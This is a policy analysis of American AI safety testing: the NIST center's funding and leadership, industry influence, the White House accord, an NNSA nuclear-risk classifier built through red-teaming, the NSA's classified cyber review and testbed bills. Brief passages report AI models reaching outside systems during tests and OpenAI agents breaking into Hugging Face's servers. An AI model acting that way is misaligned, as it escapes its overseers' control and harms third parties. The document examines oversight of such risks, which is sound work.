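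The center can test open-weight models without their developers' permission, but only after release. By then a warning is of limited use because the developer can't recall downloaded copies, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can change it or switch it off. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so a test of the model without them comes closer to what the public will get. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more to gain than most from a test before release, yet neither of NIST's announcements mentions these models. Khan identifies a similar gap in OpenAI's proposed incident reports, since the developer of an open-weight model can't observe what happens to it after release.

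### Money, staff and influence

The center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that time, the number of companies with announced agreements rose from none to five. AP puts the center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, but it counts the center's funds as $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

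The center needs the money mostly to hire people. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so Khan expects the main costs to be secure computer systems and experts whom AI companies would pay much more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the center would benefit from more resources and that such experts were hard to recruit. A House bill would establish the center in law and double its budget to $20 million, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

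Testing is getting harder because many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check whether the final booking is right. An agent can get the right booking and still make a huge mistake on the way, so a tester has to examine every step it took. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for this.

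The center has a small budget, but Transformer reports a widespread view that its staff include some of the best technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Its larger problem may be that officials can ignore it. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision to impose controls as resulting from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations had little influence.

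### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but dropped Burns within days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was on bad terms. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the Department's account that it selected someone else while Burns was still in the hiring process.

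Caution about such an appointment is defensible because Burns would have overseen tests of a former employer's models. But if the center excluded people with industry experience, it would also lose Christiano and would struggle to replace its other experts. Khan considers movement between the companies and the center almost unavoidable and recommends the usual protections, such as having officials step aside from decisions about former employers and wait before taking certain jobs. If the Post's account is correct, the White House was objecting to one company rather than applying a general rule about conflicts of interest.

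Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST at the end of June, took over as acting head. In November, AP reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

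### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 CNA carried a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. In November two former officials told AP anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

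Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Anthropic's models lends some support to this argument, since the center had done the technical work but was barely involved in the decision. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings for political reasons or to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, also sees a wider attempt to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

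The center already had little independence. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run it six months earlier, or around April, and officials ordered the pause in publication in June. The center's formal place in the Commerce Department did not prevent either step. Moving staff closer to the president may well get their findings heard, but an informal reporting line does not protect them if the findings are unwelcome.

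### Has the industry captured it?

Companies have openly tried to shape the center. Writing to the White House for OpenAI in March 2025, Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies voluntarily give the government access and information in exchange for relief from 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. Companies that took part would get liability protection, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

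In a second submission in October, Lehane (2025) repeated the offer and named the center, proposing that Congress free companies from state laws on frontier safety "if companies partner with the CAISI". Lehane also asked the government to staff the center fully, publish comparisons of foreign AI systems, and exempt sensitive technical data that companies share with the center from freedom of information requests.

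Scholars have begun to study how the industry influences AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on public comments to regulators, cites a 2024 study of regulatory capture in AI governance by Kevin Wei and colleagues, and a 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge on how "AI safety" is "leveraged against regulatory oversight". OpenAI's 2025 proposals are a fairly clear example of what Yew and Judge's title describes, because they would let a company escape binding state rules by volunteering for federal safety tests that it could ignore.

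The proposals also resemble the restricted benefits that Stigler described. OpenAI wanted the offer to cover companies of all sizes, but the center had too few staff to partner with all of them, so some would have remained under state law. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this, and the extra staff and start-up strategy it requested would have let more companies in.

The government adopted part of what OpenAI asked for. In March 2025 Lehane suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies. The administration renamed the institute three months later, and by May 2026 NIST was describing the center as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change, because a new, business-friendly administration might have had the same idea. When Khan wrote in June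 2026, Congress had not granted OpenAI's larger request, to override state AI laws, and California's frontier safety law was in force.

Papers disagree about how likely regulatory capture is in the AI industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than officials do. Policymakers who realise how little they know then seek advice from companies with a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. It predicts that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, universities and media companies, would put at least as much pressure on a central regulator as technology companies would. This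 history is useful, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which had proposed exchanging access for legal relief a month before the 2025 paper.

OpenAI has since changed its position. Its June 2026 blueprint would require the center to evaluate the most capable models and would give it secure funding. But the center could only recommend changes, and if it missed a legal deadline for any reason, the company could release the model without penalty. The federal system would override state laws on the same risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went to Washington that week to ask for more testing money and to argue against requiring government approval of models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

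Khan objects that under this plan the rules would be weakest when the center was busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission. Khan also thinks the companies could capture the center in a less obvious way, through the tests. The center would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their measurements, and whoever designs a test largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that the center needs the companies' knowledge, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say over their content.

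The companies' proposals differ. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint appeared, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory federal rules, including "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", and supported four California bills, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

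The claim that AI companies have captured the center can't be tested if requests for a weak tester and requests for a strict one both count as evidence. The first can be read as an attempt to avoid scrutiny, and the second as an attempt to burden smaller rivals. The center's conduct would be better evidence, for example if it dropped a finding after a company complained or tested its partners more gently than other firms. No such case is publicly known, but the center has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would be unlikely to discover a new one.

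The evidence of political interference is stronger. Administration officials stopped the reports, and they reportedly removed a director for having worked at a particular company. Neither action obviously served the industry as a whole. OpenAI had asked for annual reports on the center's evaluations, and the administration's restrictions on Anthropic's models did not benefit Anthropic. This would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the industry itself to be behind the change, but the public still loses independent information about the models.

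### Auditors chosen by the companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed reports from several of the companies that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of checks that the companies promised:

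- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of the layers involves a government tester. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

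Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies committed to hiring their auditors by the end of the month and having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

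Outside auditors should still be better than companies checking only themselves. They may also see more than the center does, because the accord covers a company's controls during training as well as the finished model. But an auditor that displeases its client can lose the contract. Khan raised this problem in June, when OpenAI proposed annual audits, and suggested that companies change auditors regularly and that someone other than the company choose them. Khan also doubted that there were enough qualified auditors, and argued that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

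The administration says it will not rely on the companies' word. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, suggested in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action. He left open who would verify compliance. The center has the most relevant experience, but on its present budget, the same few people who test the models would also have to check the auditors' work.

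In autumn 2026, California passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The federal accord has no equivalent process.

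## Classified expertise on nuclear and cyber risks

A private auditor can check whether an AI company follows its own safety procedures, but cannot determine alone whether the company's model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is classified unless the government has declassified it, even if a private person worked it out independently. A full test would need questions about the hardest steps and an answer key, and only people with security clearances may see that key.

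A company can still test its model on the physics in published textbooks. But if the model goes beyond them, the company cannot tell whether the answer is correct or merely plausible, and only a correct answer would be much use to someone building a bomb.

The government's advantage is smaller in cybersecurity than in nuclear risks. No law makes knowledge of software flaws secret from the start, and AI companies employ security experts who can write difficult tests themselves. Intelligence agencies can add what they know about foreign governments' methods and about weaknesses in the country's own defences.

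### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024 experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began "red teaming" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it give dangerous help. They worked in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

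After a year of this, the two sides started to build a safeguard, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. It is a classifier, a program that separates conversations that suggest an attempt to develop a nuclear weapon from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of warning signs, and kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic then used the list to build the classifier.

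Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the process.

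In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures show roughly what the test contained. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must be 5.2% of the harmful share:

harmful share = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 27% of the prompts were therefore harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which implies a little over 80 harmless prompts. That is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of correctly passing all 80.

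A false-positive rate of 1% would matter a good deal because real attempts to build a bomb are rare. If one in 1,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous, then out of 100,000 conversations the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic gave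 no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. It also did not reveal what the NNSA had learned about Claude's ability to help with a weapon.

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that any developer could build a similar safeguard "in partnership with NNSA". Copying the method takes few resources, but the partnership depends on whether the NNSA will commit its experts' time, and Anthropic described no way for a small company to apply. Developers of open-weight models would also gain less from a classifier, since they cannot monitor the copies that other people download.

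### Specialists from several agencies

No single agency has all the classified knowledge that a tester might need, so the US center at NIST draws on the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified environments. A company can deal only with the center and still have its model examined by people who work on weapons or intelligence.

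Four weeks later, President Trump gave the leading role in cyber testing to an intelligence agency instead.

### The June 2026 executive order

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026, gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

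In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, and they would jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The aim was to let critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences before attackers had the same tools. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

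Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe them instead as a period before public release.

The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the non-profit's lawsuit for government records, the government first let a limited set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining the choice, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Department used legal powers separate from the framework, but any company deciding whether to volunteer would have noticed the directive. De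 Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that companies have cooperated because they expect to fare worse if they resist.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official said the government did not have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would receive the details.

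People briefed at the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that were nearly ready for release.

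Testing a nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of what the public will get, but leaves the company less time to fix problems. The company may also have used the model internally for months before any official sees it. Part of the framework may reduce that risk by limiting employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the company's own employees.

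Open-weight models fall outside the framework. Nolan reports that some observers think this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others argue that it may push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model. The exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models, which worry US officials more than most other models do.

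OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. They jointly asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a model, and the White House agreed, according to a Politico report relayed by Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The request may well have been reasonable, since developers run such comparisons routinely. But the three companies helped shape rules that many of their rivals have never read, and outsiders cannot find out what else they asked for. Dal Bó's survey of regulatory capture calls this kind of influence informational lobbying. The companies' influence is hard to judge because the government has published neither the draft nor the final text.

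### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Later that month, the two sides agreed on which records the government would look for. Even so, the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

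Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter of 30 October in which the government listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Among other grounds, the government cited a national security exemption that applies only to classified information, but the official's remark in August had implied that the framework was not classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

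The other records include 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that it had to withhold the messages because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to it. This suggests that officials may choose partners from lists of existing customers. If so, a rural hospital or small utility that buys nothing from a frontier developer may never be considered, although the order names such organisations among those it is meant to protect.

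The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency sought access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The case for secrecy

A published cyber test would show foreign governments which attacks American officials worry about and which they have overlooked. Its questions would also get into training data and inflate later scores. Publishing the NNSA's warning signs would likewise most help the people they are meant to catch. A columnist in Semafor's *View* adds that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

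Events in December 2026 support this argument. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Companies could hardly have reported such discoveries through a public process without alerting criminals before banks and hospitals had time to prepare.

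But the same episode shows how far private contacts can go. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration asked companies to pause this line of research, partly because it feared China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all of them did so. In a summary posted with the article's text, interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* highlights a report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. The June order created no power to reject a model, so if the report is right, either the companies complied voluntarily or the government relied on some other authority.

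### Why nobody can check the result

NIST hides the questions in its blind tests but publishes the task and the scoring rules, so readers can notice that its video test appears to penalise false alarms too heavily. The NSA's entire benchmark is classified, so a similar error could go unnoticed for years. A threshold that is too low makes the government delay harmless models. If the threshold is too high, or the test measures the wrong skills, a dangerous model reaches the public while officials believe it is safe.

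The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds another weakness in the NSA's double role, which is that its director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because calling a model "covered" gives the agency a claim to early access, and it could use the model in its own work. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced a decision, but people outside government could not find such evidence if it existed.

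A developer has little basis for disputing officials' assessment of its model. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the developer may learn that its model is over the threshold without learning which tasks led to that result. It cannot repeat the test or show that the testers made an error. The order, like most executive orders, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Organisations that want to become trusted partners are even worse off because they do not know the criteria and may not know that officials have rejected them.

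Other safety regulators manage with less secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that approvals for drugs, vehicles and environmental permits involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can eventually review. The comparison is imperfect because a published crash test does not help anyone cause a crash. Still, it fits the procedural parts of the framework, such as deadlines, participation and appeals, and Protect Democracy asked for those rather than the classified benchmark.

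### Partial remedies

The government could let outsiders with security clearances check the test. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using research centres that the Defense Department funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and relevant experts, and do not depend on AI developers for money. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so these centres would be checking part of the department that funds them. They would probably catch technical errors, but might be slower to tell the NSA that it had set the threshold to suit itself. Cleared staff working for Congress or the courts would be more independent, though fewer of them would understand the tests.

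De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the methods secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The encryption key length or processor speed that brings a product under control has been public, while the government's methods for assessing products have stayed classified. Cyber ability is harder to express as one number, so De Mooy suggests a rough public screen, based on computing power or particular abilities, that would let developers know whether to expect a review. Computing power would be easy to check but a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

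Agencies could also publish a summary after each review, giving the model's name, the subjects tested and a broad result. This is possible even in a highly secret field. Anthropic published detection figures for the nuclear classifier, and readers can use them to work out where testing was limited without seeing any prompts. AI companies have released much more about their own failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI published a 37-page report within about six weeks. On the same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done.

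The criteria for trusted partners would be the easiest part to publish. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write them in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, based on the function an organisation performs. Publishing the criteria would let a water company see whether it qualified, and the government could still keep the customer lists and the tests secret.

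## Laws that authorise public testbeds and datasets

Executive orders, private agreements and agencies' general powers shape most of the American help described so far. The US center at NIST has no formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so the administration could rename it twice without asking Congress. A statute could settle who may use public tests and what happens to the results, and would be harder for a later administration to undo.

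South Korea already has such a law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. It covers training data, test sites, support for verification and certification, and help for small firms. The government also offers training datasets through its AI Hub platform. In the United States, the main proposals are still bills.

In a statute, "shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission. Phrases such as "as the Director considers appropriate" or "to the extent practicable" leave part of a duty to the agency's discretion.

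### The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act

U.S. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February 2026, with one more co-sponsor from each party. A software trade association and two groups that campaign on AI safety supported the bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

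The bill would give the NIST center a basis in law. It would also create a separate testbed programme under NIST and the Energy Department, which owns the national laboratories. Participation would be voluntary, and NIST's director would gain no new enforcement power.

The bill defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism, "virtual or otherwise", equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". This covers software on a server as well as a laboratory. The transparency requirement is in some tension with other provisions, which require officials to use classified testbeds where necessary and let companies keep their material secret. The bill does not specify to whom a test must be transparent.

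| Subject | What officials must do | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testbed programme | Set it up within a year | Which companies take part |
| National laboratories | Pay for what they use, unless they get a waiver | Whether to use the laboratories' computers, testbeds and experts |
| Foundation models | Run a programme of voluntary tests | How many models to test, and in what order |
| Test results | Protect what companies label confidential | Whether to publish combined, anonymous results |
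| Public data | List priorities and pick 20 datasets | Whether to create or improve any data |

Some of the firmest duties are minor. Officials must organise a hackathon to look for security flaws, with no exception for when it is impracticable. But they may choose whether to use the national laboratories' computers and experts, which are the main reason for involving the Energy Department. They must develop tests in versions that need high, medium and low amounts of computing, but only where practicable. The low-computing versions could help small firms a good deal, since these firms could perhaps run them themselves.

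Officials must give priority to security weaknesses, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own and threats from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether their tests apply to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The law therefore mentions the kind of model a small, specialised biology company might develop, although such a company has no obvious route into the center's present testing.

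The agencies could meet some of these duties through existing programmes, which the bill allows. In April 2026 the Energy Department launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Utilities, grid operators, vendors and research organisations can upload a model, attack it and measure how easily it leaks information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The Department did not need a new statute for this, but a statute would add a duty to keep offering such tests and to open them beyond one sector.

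That duty would lapse seven years after the bill became law. Since the agencies would have a year to start the programme, it might run for only six years. Within three years of its start, they would have to evaluate how well it encouraged partnerships and how much it affected the use of AI. Neither measure covers whether the tests found dangerous faults or whether small firms got into the programme, so it could be rated well even if it failed at both.

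Congress would also get a progress report within a year of enactment. But the agencies have the same year to set up the programme, so the first report could contain very little.

### Choosing among applicants

The bill mentions "companies of all sizes" among the possible partners but reserves nothing for small ones. It sets no criteria for choosing among applicants and no deadline for answering them. A company that the agencies turn away has no right to an explanation or an appeal.

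The voluntary tests for foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) come closest to a promise of access. Under the bill, the agencies "shall" run a programme that gives vendors of these models, and of agents and robots built on them, "the opportunity to voluntarily test". A vendor might argue from this wording that the agencies cannot shut it out altogether. But an agency with the staff to test only three models a year would still have to choose which three. A rejected vendor could sue under general administrative law, but judges usually look for a standard to measure a decision against, and the bill contains very little that could serve as one.

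S. 3952 does set such standards in section 202, which allows federal prizes for solving hard problems in AI. Officials must publish a precise statement of each problem, the measures of success and the method of checking entries, and must develop rules on eligibility and judging. Within 60 days of awarding a prize, the agency must describe the winning entry to Congress. The extra care may be because prizes involve public money, but a place in a government test can also be worth money.

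There is a reasonable case for leaving the testbed rules open, because Congress can't easily predict which models will need testing in 2032, and criteria fixed in 2026 could exclude people who should qualify. The bill could require the agencies to write, publish and revise their own criteria. They would also have to give reasons for each decision, because the 2016 proving ground competition had published criteria and the Department of Transportation still could not explain its choices two years later.

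S. 3952 does more about who works inside the agencies. It would double, from 15 to 30, the number of technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority. It also covers "temporary fellows", who work for an agency without being federal employees and may be paid by someone else, including a company with an interest in the agency's decisions. Each fellow would have to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions", and the agency's inspector general would audit every year who pays the fellows and what they do. The audits would go to Congress and the White House budget office, though the bill does not require anyone to publish them. This would make one route to regulatory capture easier for those two bodies to see.

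### Who pays

Section 104 requires NIST, the National Science Foundation and "any other applicable entities" to reimburse the Energy Department, under an agreement, for the computers, testbeds or experts it provides. The bill authorises no new money for the testbed programme, so NIST would have to make these payments from its existing budget.

"Any other applicable entities" might include a company that uses a national laboratory through the programme. If so, a start-up could face a charge that a large developer would easily afford. The bill has no reduced rate for small firms.

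Section 104 lets "the Secretary" waive reimbursement when necessary or appropriate for the Commerce Department's missions, but it does not make clear which secretary it means. The testbed section defines "the Secretary" as the Secretary of Energy, but only for that section, and section 104 begins with the Secretary of Commerce. The power to waive could therefore belong to the Energy Department, which is owed the money, or to the Commerce Department, whose agency owes it. The Secretary of Energy seems more likely, because another clause bars Commerce officials from using the Energy Department's money.

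### Confidential on the company's say-so

Under S. 3952, a company that contributes material to the center or the testbed programme would decide for itself what is confidential, and whatever it labels confidential would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Ordinarily, when somebody asks an agency for a company's records, the agency has to judge whether the company's claim of confidentiality is valid, and the person asking can challenge that decision in court. The bill's wording leaves the agency and the court little to judge.

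Exempting a model's weights or source code from disclosure is sensible, because a company would never hand them over if a rival could request them. Exempting test results would be more troubling. One clause limits who can see content that a company provided voluntarily, but the exemption from disclosure covers "any confidential content", and a company could argue that this includes the government's findings about its model.

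Officials may still publish "aggregated, deidentified information", which would be of some use if hundreds of companies took part. But if officials tested five frontier models and one readily helped with cyberattacks, the public would learn only that one in five is dangerous, and a hospital choosing between them would not know which to avoid. NIST publishes every developer's face recognition test results by name, and developers keep entering the tests.

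The confidentiality clause may also be too strict for the programme itself. The testbed section allows only the company and NIST to see confidential content. This excludes the Energy Department, although it would run the programme jointly and its laboratories might carry out the tests. The sponsors presumably did not intend this. Officials could ask each company for permission, but that would give the company a say in who examines its model.

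### Companies under foreign control

An entity under the "ownership, control, or influence" of the government of a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) could not use any of the center's resources. The ban applies to a company that such a government has the power to direct, even if the government has never used that power. NIST's director must work with other agencies to set criteria for identifying these companies but need not publish them, so a start-up with a Chinese investor might not know whether it was barred.

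Another difficulty is that the definition looks like a test for defence contractors. The foreign government's power must be able both to lead to unauthorised access to classified information and to harm the performance of a contract that requires access to such information. Read literally, the definition might not cover a state-owned company that has no classified contracts.

The ban also applies only to the center. The testbed section has no such ban, though the bill's general rules on research security would still apply. NIST runs its face recognition tests outside the center, so the Chinese companies that enter them could probably continue to do so.

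### Public data

Section 201 covers datasets that anyone can use. It would require the White House science office to list priorities for federal spending on data for training and evaluating AI, and to identify 20 priority datasets. The office would have to favour results of publicly funded research and data that private firms would be unlikely to pay for, and consider whether the data represent the whole American population and would be useful to small and medium-sized businesses. It would also have to invite public comments before finishing the list.

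This process is more open than anything in the testbed section, but the law requires nothing further once the list of 20 priorities is published. Agencies "may" then set up projects to create or improve the data, but an administration can comply with the law without improving any of it.

The bill is fairly weak on quality as well. Officials only have to consider whether a dataset represents the whole population, so they could still go ahead with an unrepresentative one. The center would have to develop best practices on minimum data quality in biology, chemistry and other sciences, but the bill doesn't require the 20 datasets to meet them.

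Publishing data openly also creates problems. The bill forbids sharing data with countries that the Commerce Secretary considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, yet people in those countries can download whatever an agency puts online. Published data also cannot serve as a blind test. The bill asks the science office to recommend secure computing environments where people could work with restricted federal data under controlled access, which could partly solve these problems.

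In June 2026 the House science committee approved two separate bills on data. The first would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal datasets for AI training, and the committee added a requirement that they comply with privacy law. The second would establish by law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot project that gives researchers and students computing power and data. The committee recorded a vote of 29 to 0 on each. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the second bill, feared that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

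### Testing what the government uses

Ben Ray Luján and four other senators introduced a narrower testbed bill in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), or TEST AI Act, covers AI systems that federal agencies use. Under the bill, NIST would run a pilot programme to find out whether testbeds can produce good standards for measuring these systems. The office of Sen. Risch (2025), one of the sponsors, described the aim as making sure that the government's AI is "trustworthy, secure, and objective".

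Developers would benefit indirectly, because a company selling to the government would know better what its product must achieve. They would not get a right to have anything tested. The definition of a testbed reflects the difference in purpose from S. 3952. It adds security and omits trustworthiness and usability.

The Energy Secretary has a good deal of control over this programme. The two departments must sign an agreement giving NIST access to the Energy Department's staff and facilities, but only "as may be necessary and as determined by the Secretary of Energy". NIST's director must therefore build testbeds without a guarantee of that access.

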